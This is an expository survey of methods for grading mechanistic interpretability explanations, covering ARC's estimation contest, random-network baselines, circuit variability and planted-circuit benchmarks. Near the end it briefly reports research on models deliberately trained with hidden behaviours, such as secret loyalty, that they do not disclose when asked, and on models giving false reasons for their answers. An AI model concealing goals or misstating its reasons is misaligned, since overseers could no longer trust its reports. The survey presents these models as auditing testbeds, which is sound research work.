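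These results show that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling, but not that it can grade an explanation. Random networks have no learned mechanism to explain, and the method works because their activations are close to normally distributed. In a trained network, particular higher-order relationships can matter a lot, and an estimator would need information about which ones. ARC hopes to build up that information during training, but this remains a plan.

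### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Even for random networks, the method gets worse with depth. In May 2026, ARC opened a contest to improve it with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such contests. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants submit a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to use no sampling.

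The results of the first main phase didn't support this. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width. The Phase 1 networks were 32 layers deep and 256 neurons wide, a ratio of 1/8, compared with 1/64 in their experiment. Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 neurons wide, a ratio of 1/64, to make methods like theirs more competitive.

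*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's summary of the published entries, gives more detail, though many of the highest-scoring teams published nothing. One team found that the gain from a version of ARC's method that tracks relationships among up to three neurons fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at a depth of 32. The same team had more success combining mechanistic estimates with sampling. They estimated the average activations in the sixth layer mechanistically and used them to correct the sampling error, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 2.4.

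Other strong entries ran the network on about 66,000 inputs, chosen carefully and without randomness. ARC had offered the absence of random sampling as a rough sign that a method is mechanistic, but these methods still estimated the network's average from the inputs they tried. To tell whether an estimate reflects the network's structure, a grader has to look at how the method works as well as its score.

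### Bits depend on the encoding

The number of bits in an explanation depends on what the grader treats as given. ARC counted one bit for noticing that the last gate in the Boolean circuit was an OR, because it considered only AND and OR. If it had treated all 16 possible two-input gates as equally likely, the same observation would have needed four bits. ARC also counted no bits for the idea of comparing the two halves. Counting even one would have made the pattern of NOT gates a slightly worse explanation than the OR gate alone, instead of a slightly better one.

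The choice of encoding may not matter much for long descriptions, because switching from one general-purpose encoding to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible if the total is in the millions. But if the total is 23 or 40, a few bits can change the conclusion. For example, the figure of 22 bits for the near-equal coefficients in the 10-parameter network is based on the assumption that such close matches are rare. If some property of training tended to make the coefficients equal, the match would be less surprising and the explanation would take fewer bits.

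A grader can reduce the problem by fixing the encoding before comparing explanations, then checking whether their ranking stays the same under other reasonable encodings. In ARC's example, the complete explanation would still rank first by a wide margin, but the order of the two partial ones is not meaningful.

Computing time has a similar weakness. ARC's methods for random networks use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling but often take longer to run, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. AIcrowd had to specify how much computation each operation counted as, and in Phase 2 it banned all computation that its counter couldn't measure.

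### Estimates that people cannot understand

None of these scores requires that a person can follow the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks could be as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would read them instead of a person. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

Besides the prizes for the best scores, the contest offers a separate prize for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. In ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the judges say they are less interested in entries that rely on finely tuned constants or on opaque code written by language models, however well they score.

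An unreadable explanation may be enough to estimate how often a network will fail. Someone who wants to correct the network or argue about its reasons needs an explanation that people can use, and should test that separately, for instance by checking whether people predict the network's behaviour better with the explanation than without it. A readable explanation, in turn, may not yield a good estimate. ARC's account of the five neurons in the 432-parameter network is easy to follow, but nobody has managed to turn it into one.

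## Comparing the score with chance and with rival explanations

Mechanistic estimates have to be compared with random sampling, and every other score needs a baseline too. A circuit that reproduces 87% of a behaviour is impressive if random circuits of the same size reproduce 5%, but not if they reproduce 85%. Even a score far above chance doesn't single out one explanation if a hundred rivals get the same score.

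### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers make similarly misleading discoveries. They gave the language model BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. The probe could do this because a random network still passes on some information about which words it received. But a researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy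 might have concluded that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

Their remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies. A small p means that the score would be unusual for a network that had learned nothing. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a single copy that matches the real network is enough to miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

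The team tried this with 20 random copies on three kinds of probe. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted a place's location from its name in a small Pythia model. The token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, already contained some geographical information, so the team kept them and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did better than probes on the random ones.

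Randomising the whole model tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the layers after them added anything. With so few random copies, a failure is weak evidence that training made no difference. The sentiment probes' advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the test a very low bar.

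### Random circuits

For circuits, a random circuit in the trained network is often a more informative comparison than a network with random weights, which usually can't do the task and so has no behaviour to explain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied 75 circuits in five Pythia models, and each circuit was more accurate than all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. By the formula above, p is 1/101 for each circuit.

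This was an easy test to pass because the researchers picked the random edges independently, without requiring them to connect to each other. The circuits in the largest model kept about 2.8% of its edges. A random set of that size would include all the edges of a given three-edge path only about once in 45,000 tries, so it would consist mostly of fragments that can't carry information from the input to the output. Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test was much harder to pass because it used random circuits as large as 90% of the model. Another option is to build random circuits from complete paths, or to give them the same number of heads in each layer as the proposed circuit.

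### Plausible features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers often grade the features they learn by how well text labels predict where those features are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used three kinds of copy: one with new weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, one that also kept the trained token embeddings, and one with the model's weights from before training.

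A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version scored higher in the smallest. The team also ran the trained model with every token's embedding replaced by fresh random noise, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance, so fuzzing can at least detect useless labels.

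The labels for the random networks are probably not useless. A random network turns each occurrence of "stop" into a similar activation vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "stop", and the label "the word stop" is then correct. The mistake would be to treat the feature as something the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that tells the two apart, the entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens:

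H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that is equally active on eight has an entropy of three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, whose features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy isn't proof of an abstract concept, since the run with random noise had high entropy throughout.

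The result may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that words are already sparse, since any one word is absent from most texts, while a useful chess concept doesn't have to be rare.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they froze the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In a third, they froze the weights that determine when each feature is active. Across several autoencoder designs, tested mostly on Gemma 2 2B, these restricted versions did almost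 as well as fully trained ones.

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of the text labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the restricted version that matched full training on text labels was the one whose directions could move, so its dictionary was not simply random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to some other, learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 allows for substantial learning. The results show that moving further than this barely improves a dictionary's test scores, but not that any random dictionary would pass the tests.

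In a separate experiment, the team built artificial vectors from 3,200 features, so they knew the correct dictionary. Some features were much more common than others, and about 20 were active at a time. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

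Randomised controls help to rule out chance but not rival explanations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which should come with a measure of uncertainty. The researcher first specifies the questions the explanation should answer, the explanations that are eligible, and a way to measure errors. For the IOI circuit, the questions might be how the logit difference changes when someone ablates various sets of heads, the eligible explanations might be all circuits of up to 30 heads, and the error might be the squared difference between the predicted and actual change. The best explanation, e, minimises the average error

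L(e) = E_q[D(answer of the network to q, answer of e to q)]

where q is a question drawn at random and D the error.

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several tie for the lowest error, collecting more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. Ties can occur even when every measurement is exact. For example, a researcher can measure precisely how much ablating one head changes the output, but if another head can do the same job, the researcher can't conclude from that measurement that the mechanism is in the first head.

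### How many explanations fit one tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al.) measures how many explanations tie in practice by training networks small enough to test nearly every possible explanation. The main example is a network that computes XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

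They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network and kept those that always gave the right answer. Then they worked through each of these circuits layer by layer, listing every logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with each neuron's activations. Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and tried every assignment of the intermediate results to sets of neurons. They kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, leaving out redundant versions.

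| Candidates | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 (an average of 535.8 each) |
| Assignments of the two algorithms to neurons | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect assignments, so the test could not determine which algorithm the network used or where.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In another of the team's networks, two interpretations assign the same gates to every neuron except the output, which is fed by two neurons, P and Q. One interpretation treats the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P". These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which happens on none of the four possible inputs. A researcher could create that state by combining P's activation from one input with Q's from another, and the two interpretations would then predict different outputs.

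The assignments to neurons have already passed swapping tests, but some of them also differ only in name. In the same network, two of the algorithms use the same neurons, and each intermediate result in one is the negation of its counterpart in the other. One has "A or B" and "not both", while the other has "neither A nor B" and "both". Other assignments really do differ, for example in which of two neurons holds the result "A or B".

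Larger networks had far more explanations. When the team increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are lower bounds, because for these networks the team only searched circuits that left out more than 30% of the parts. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

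These networks are much simpler than a language model, and they had far more capacity than one logic gate requires. When the team trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four, and then levelled off. A language model has to use its weights for a huge number of tasks, which might leave less room for rival explanations, but it also has far more parts from which to build them.

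Méloux and colleagues tested one larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search, and they contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit for the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuits or at least 3,209. They conclude that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why. They also point out that choosing the smallest circuit would not have singled out one explanation in their experiments.

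### How circuits vary with the data

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat the search and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on the IOI task, the greater-than task, and a task that requires the verb to agree with its subject. Their measure of an edge's importance on one prompt is

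S = (output with the edge's value taken from an altered prompt) − (normal output)

A researcher finds a circuit by averaging S over many prompts and keeping the edges that matter most. The team repeated the search on 100 datasets, each resampled from the original prompts. They also reworded prompts, altered them in different ways, and changed how they averaged S.

The exact importance of an edge varied widely from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small, the only model where measuring it was computationally feasible. The gradient-based approximations that most researchers use added further error. The circuits also changed substantially under nearly every kind of variation.

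Selecting edges by a cutoff makes small errors matter more. Suppose an edge's importance averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√100, or 0.02. If the cutoff is also 0.05, the edge gets into the circuit about half the time. Two searches of the same network on fresh samples of prompts would disagree on about half of such edges.

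An edge may matter more for some sentences than for others, so variation between prompts isn't necessarily a fault in the explanation. More prompts would give a more precise average, but they would not help if two pathways are interchangeable and the search has to keep one of them. To distinguish sampling error from real differences in mechanism, researchers have to test what the different circuits do.

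### Seventy-five circuits in five models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a test, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence. Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. The team created five conditions by drawing the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and from a mixture of all four. The rule for finding the answer is the same in every condition. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, using a method that goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one if doing so hardly changes the output.

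They measured how similar two circuits were with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or about 0.67.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
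| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted for rare words and one extracted for common words share little more than a third of their combined edges. This is weak evidence that the model handles the two differently, because two circuits for the same kind of word overlap hardly any more, and each circuit does almost as well on the other conditions as on its own.

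The edges in at least three of the five conditions' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. The edges in all five recovered much less, from 67% in the 160M model down to 14% in the largest. One would expect this if the model has several routes to the answer and each search keeps a different selection of them.

A node test would have hidden how incomplete the circuit was, because it also keeps edges outside the circuit. When the team ran a node test on the core common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than in the edge test. In the largest model, accuracy was about 97% in the node test and about 12% in the edge test.

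One of the study's headline figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The team added "band-specific" edges, defined as those found in only one condition's circuit, to the common core. Other conditions gained 81–97% as much accuracy as the condition the edges came from. But in every model, the source condition's gain equals the whole gap between the core and its full circuit. This suggests that the team added all of that condition's edges outside the core, including many that other conditions' circuits also contain. If so, it is unsurprising that the other conditions benefited. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem, because they come from running whole circuits.

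Transfer was also uneven. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands got 92% on the more common words, while circuits for the more common words got 72% on the rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were larger, which probably explains the difference. When the team repeated the study with subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference in transfer reversed in four of the five models. Circuits for different bands again had different edges but did almost as well on each other's data as on their own.

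A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for a circuit's own condition also remained. The team attributes it to resampling because it disappeared when they ablated with zeros instead. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models almost to chance, leaving little room for an advantage to appear. The advantage could be real, but it is too small to support a claim that rare words have their own mechanism.

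### A control with two real mechanisms

A finding of no difference is more convincing if the test can detect a difference when there is one. The same team therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which to follow. Under the first rule, as in the main task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last token and copy the token that followed it. Under the second, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training.

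Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the team ablated the attention heads and the MLPs after the first layer in turn. In six of the seven, ablating the heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the MLPs damaged only the memorised answers. The team then applied the same search to these six.

Overlap averaged 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Chance overlap for circuits of these sizes would be about 0.141. Accuracy was 99.9% on a circuit's own rule and 57.7% on the other rule, where the model had to choose between the answers the two rules would give. All six models met the criteria the team had set in advance for a real difference.

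So the method can detect separate mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. That separation is about as clear as a transformer could have, and the team had excluded the model in which it was less clear. The control doesn't show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their heads, or that use the same edges at different positions in the text.

### Repeating the search and reporting what passes

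The first step is to extract the circuit several times, using a fresh sample of prompts each time. The Pythia team recommends at least three extractions, and five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits required about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten each, but a researcher with only one circuit can't tell which edges would turn up again. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions for the same condition.

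The team also recommends keeping the edges that appear in most extractions. This removes noise but can also remove a mechanism. If a network has three interchangeable routes and each extraction keeps a different one, no route appears in most of them, and this rule discards all three. The researcher should therefore test the combined circuit again, edge by edge, and report how often each edge appeared.

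The next step is to run each circuit on the data used to find the others. If two circuits have different edges but do equally well on each other's data, the difference is not evidence of different mechanisms. If accuracy falls sharply, the researcher has a reason to look for a second mechanism. The researcher should also run the same tests on random circuits and, where they make sense, networks with random weights, to show how much of each score is due to chance.

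Finally, researchers should report all the passing explanations they found and the range of their scores, not just the neatest explanation. The parts that all of them share are the safest to rely on. Where they differ, researchers can look for an intervention for which they predict different results, as with the two interpretations of the XOR network's output. If no such intervention exists, some researchers would accept any of the explanations that is useful for their purpose, but claiming to have found *the* circuit would still be unjustified.

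## Trying the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Repeating a search shows whether its result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong. To check how far they can trust a test, researchers apply it to a network whose mechanism they know, and grade the right explanation alongside several wrong ones. A good test accepts the right one and rejects the others. A grader needs to know both how often the test rejects right explanations and how often it accepts wrong ones, because a test that accepts everything never makes the first error.

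Even when a network is said to have a "ground truth," researchers often don't know its full mechanism. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the rule that generated the data from the features that influence the model's predictions, because the model may have learned a different rule. Even a correct list of influential features leaves out which internal parts of the model use them and how, so it doesn't describe the mechanism.

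| Network | What researchers know | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer compiled from a program | Every step, and the weights that carry it out | Which edges count as the circuit, since this depends on the ablation |
| Network trained to contain a chosen circuit | Which heads and MLPs hold each variable, as far as the swaps used in training can tell | How those parts compute the variables |
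| Small network trained on a logic gate | The right output for every input | Which of the possible circuits the network uses |
| Language model trained to follow a hidden rule | Roughly what it does | Where and how it does it |

The logic-gate networks can reveal a bad test even though nobody knows their mechanism. If two explanations that can't both be right pass the same test, at least one of them passed by mistake. This happened in Méloux and colleagues' enumeration.

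### The positional edge in a compiled transformer

Tracr is a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a standard transformer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) used it in *Tracr* to compile programs that count tokens, sort lists and check parentheses. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published 121 programs with their compiled weights in *TracrBench*.

Miller and colleagues studied a compiled transformer that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The network has two layers, but it doesn't use the first attention head or the second MLP. The first MLP marks each "x", and the second layer's head averages the marks over the positions so far. That head also has an edge directly from the input, but uses only the position of each token from it.

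Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Setting the edge to zero deletes the positions, so the head can no longer select which tokens to average, and the edge counts. Resampling replaces the edge's value with the one from another text, such as z, w, w, y, x. The third token is still third, so nothing the head uses has changed, and the edge doesn't count.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier compared three methods for finding circuits, using the zero-ablation circuit as the answer key. None of the methods fully recovered that circuit, because all three worked by resampling or an approximation of resampling. Miller and colleagues instead used the resampling circuit as the answer key, and changed the two methods that had ablated nodes to ablate edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this network and in one that reverses a sequence.

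Everyone understood the program, but they disagreed about whether working out the positions is part of the task. Tests on two tiny networks can't show that the methods work elsewhere, but they show that a correct method can appear to fail because the answer key was based on a different ablation.

### Training a chosen circuit into a network

Compiled transformers are unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features are in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 transformers to contain circuits they had chosen, 85 of them from Tracr programs and one a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each part of the chosen circuit to a part of the new network, and then trained the network to do three things:

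1. Give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
2. After a swap in an assigned part, give the answer that the original program gives after the same swap.
3. After a swap in an unassigned part, give the same answer as before.

Suppose that an assigned node correctly computes 3x + 2, while two unassigned nodes add x and −x. Every swap in the assigned node gives the right result, so the first two requirements don't reveal the extra nodes. The third does, because swapping either extra node alone changes the output. When Gupta and colleagues left out the third requirement, some unassigned parts affected the output. They later swapped many unassigned parts at once to discourage the networks from learning backups.

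Training of the 16 main networks continued until both kinds of swap gave the right answer 100% of the time on validation data. This guaranteed that interchange intervention accuracy would accept a correct explanation, so these networks can't test whether it does. Other ablations are a more independent check.

In each of 16 networks, Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with its mean. The networks' accuracy then ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 86%. With zeros instead of means, it ranged from 13% to 100%, with a median of 84%. A grader who required 90% accuracy would have rejected the right circuit in nine of the networks with means and in ten with zeros.

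The 0% comes from a network that outputs the proportion of x's. An answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raises the accuracy to 84%, but 0.25 is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

It is hard to tell whether the tests or the planted circuits are at fault. Training swapped in only activations from other inputs, so an unassigned part could still contribute a constant that the rest of the network relies on, much like the positions in the compiled transformer. In one network, swapping the activations of single unassigned parts changed almost no answers, but setting one such part to zero changed all of them. Gupta and colleagues write that this may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but that it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

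### Planted circuits against edited copies

A test also has to reject wrong circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten InterpBench networks and made 150 to 180 edited copies of each planted circuit. They replaced between one edge and 75% of the edges with others, keeping each copy the same size as the original.

They then compared each planted circuit with each of its copies on two measures. One was a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, using resampled values, means or zeros as replacements. The other was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full network on separate prompts, always using resampled values. They counted a mistake when the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the full network less often.

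| Replacement value | Mistakes, average over ten networks | Range | Largest average loss of agreement in any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another input's value | 3% | 0–9% | 0.3 points |
| Mean | 5% | 0–16% | 2.3 points |
| Zero | 31% | 0–77% | 61 points |

The last column covers only the pairs with a mistake. With resampling, mistakes were rare and reduced agreement very little, though the comparison favours resampling because the measure of agreement also uses it. The zero-ablation mistakes were serious. The planted circuits agreed with their networks on at least 97% of answers, so a loss of 61 points means that badly damaged copies scored better than the planted circuit.

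Agreement with the full network doesn't reliably identify the planted circuit either. Geng and colleagues also ran four discovery methods on each network and kept circuits of the same size as the planted one. In nine of the ten networks, circuits from one of the gradient methods agreed with the full network more often, on average, than the planted circuit did. In the tenth, they agreed equally often. In the network that reverses a sequence, these circuits averaged 100% agreement, compared with 97.8% for the planted circuit. A grader who chose the circuit with the highest agreement would usually have chosen a different one from the circuit the network was trained to have.

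The way edges are counted may partly explain this. Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of every part to make the planted circuits work in an edge test. One circuit grew from 30 edges to 587, many of them probably unnecessary, and a search could use the same number of edges more efficiently. The researchers acknowledge that their measure concerns only behaviour.

### Finding the planted edges

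Mueller and colleagues included a planted IOI network in their benchmark, so faithfulness can be compared with recovery of a known circuit. They measured recovery by AUROC, here for ranking the circuit's edges above other edges. They measured faithfulness on the ordinary GPT-2 small, using CMD, the distance between circuit and network averaged over circuit sizes.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
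|---|---|---|
| Ablate every edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, means | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of activations, no ablation | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The method with the best CMD was the worst at finding the planted edges, worse even than random scores. The two gradient estimates assume different ablations. Mueller and colleagues always measure CMD by resampling. The estimate that assumes mean ablation has a much worse CMD than the other, yet it found the planted edges slightly better. A good CMD may therefore partly reflect using the same ablation in the search and the test.

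The table covers only one planted network, and its two columns describe different models, so it can't show that faithfulness and recovery generally disagree. Results from planted networks also conflict. On their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues found that removing edges one at a time clearly beat the simple gradient estimate. They noticed that these networks had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. If so, the gradient method did badly because of how they had planted the circuits.

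### Language models with a hidden rule

Larger models are more realistic, but researchers can usually plant only a behaviour in them, not a mechanism. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy learned to match the decisions of a decision tree that used one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. The team kept only copies that were more than 95% accurate, but they don't claim that these models contain anything like a decision tree.

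These models are a good check on prediction tests. An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten prompts, wrote down a rule for them, and had another language model use it to predict the answers to 90 more. Some models had also learned to give reasons for their answers. One group gave the true reasons, and another cited facts that played no part in its answers.

The agent's predictions were right 81.8% of the time with true reasons and 73.0% without them. With false reasons, its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 75.0% without them, and that drop of 1.9 points is smaller than the uncertainty of about 2.3 points in each figure. Right explanations therefore raised the score, but wrong ones hardly lowered it. The agent may have noticed that the false reasons didn't fit the ten answers. A grader who sees no improvement over the baseline can't tell whether an explanation is false or merely unhelpful.

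Zhong and colleagues also gave the agent the output of various interpretability tools, one at a time. For models with no training in giving reasons, baseline accuracy was 75.0%. Relevance patching, a gradient-based method that scores how much each fact mattered, raised it to 79.7%, removing about a fifth of the errors. Features from sparse autoencoders (74.9%) and circuit tracing (73.3%) didn't help.

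The team also found that whether the rule used a fact accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It accounted for only 2% for the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final output. Which fact it was accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. A tool like this can fail the test without its output being false, because it might accurately show how the model represents a car's colour and still be useless for predicting a decision that ignores colour.

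The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator had more success with models trained on synthetic documents about the behaviour than with those trained on demonstrations of it. A benchmark with only document-trained models would have made the same auditing tools look better.

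### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

Mechanisms that people write or plant are cleaner than those that ordinary training produces, so a test that works on them may fail on ordinarily trained networks. In the planted IOI network, swapping any single part of the circuit changes the answer on 48–100% of inputs. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping a part of the published IOI circuit changes the answer on only 2.8% of inputs on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it. A test could easily separate the circuit from the rest of the planted network but fail to do so in GPT-2 small. Each InterpBench network also performs only one task, unlike a language model.

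More realistic training would reduce this problem, but it would also leave researchers less sure of what the network had learned.

Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the right circuit in these small networks won't give faithful results in the most capable language models. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about their decision rules. These arguments are a good reason to distrust a test that fails on an easy case, but only if the cause of the failure also exists in ordinary networks. The mismatched answer key in the compiled transformer had nothing to do with the methods, and unusually small gradients may occur only in InterpBench. A grader should look for causes like these before rejecting a test.

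The reply gives no reason to trust a test that passes. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits from the same discovery method, in InterpBench networks and in ordinarily trained models on four tasks. With resampling, the circuit that agreed less with the network got the better faithfulness score in 8.7% of pairs from InterpBench and 18.0% of pairs from the ordinary models. The rates were 12.0% and 27.6% with means, and 28.9% and 41.2% with zeros. The two groups differed in tasks and circuits as well as training, so the gap may have other causes, but it would be unwise to assume that a test makes as few mistakes on a learned mechanism as on a planted one.

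## Where the criteria agree and where they come apart

Each test so far has come with its own networks and explanations, so the tests are hard to compare. Applying them all to one explanation of a network small enough to work out by hand shows more clearly how they differ.

### A network with two copying heads

Suppose a network receives three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and has to output the first. Heads A and B each copy the first bit. The network outputs A OR B, which is always right. A researcher proposes that only A matters. In the table, "remove" means "set to zero".

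| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove B | 100% accurate | A OR 0 is the same as A |
| Replace B with its value on a random input | 75% accurate | When the first bit is 0, B wrongly becomes 1 half the time |
| Completeness: remove A from both circuit and network | Circuit 50%, network 100% | The circuit always outputs 0, but the network still has B |
| Minimality: remove A from the circuit | Pass | Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% |
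| Interchange: give A its value on a random input | 75% match with the proposed algorithm | When A changes from 1 to 0, B keeps the output at 1 |
| Predict the output on held-out inputs | 100% right | A always equals the output |
| Predict the effect of removing A | Wrong | The explanation implies a fall to 50%, but nothing changes |
| Count the bits left unexplained | 4 bits | B's value is unexplained on four of the eight inputs |
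| Prove a minimum accuracy | 50% | In the worst case, B is 1 whenever the first bit is 0 |
| Compare with the rival "only B matters" | Tie on every test | The heads are identical |

This count takes the OR as given and covers all eight possible inputs. Someone who knows that A copies the first bit, but treats B as an unrelated fair bit, is never surprised by the output on the four inputs that start with 1, because A alone makes it 1. On each of the four that start with 0, the output is 0 only if B is 0. This person gives that a probability of one half, so each of these outputs has one bit of surprise. One more bit of explanation, that B copies the first bit rather than negating it, removes all four bits of surprise. If the fact about A also takes one bit, explanation and surprise add up to 5 bits for "only A matters" and 2 bits for "both heads copy".

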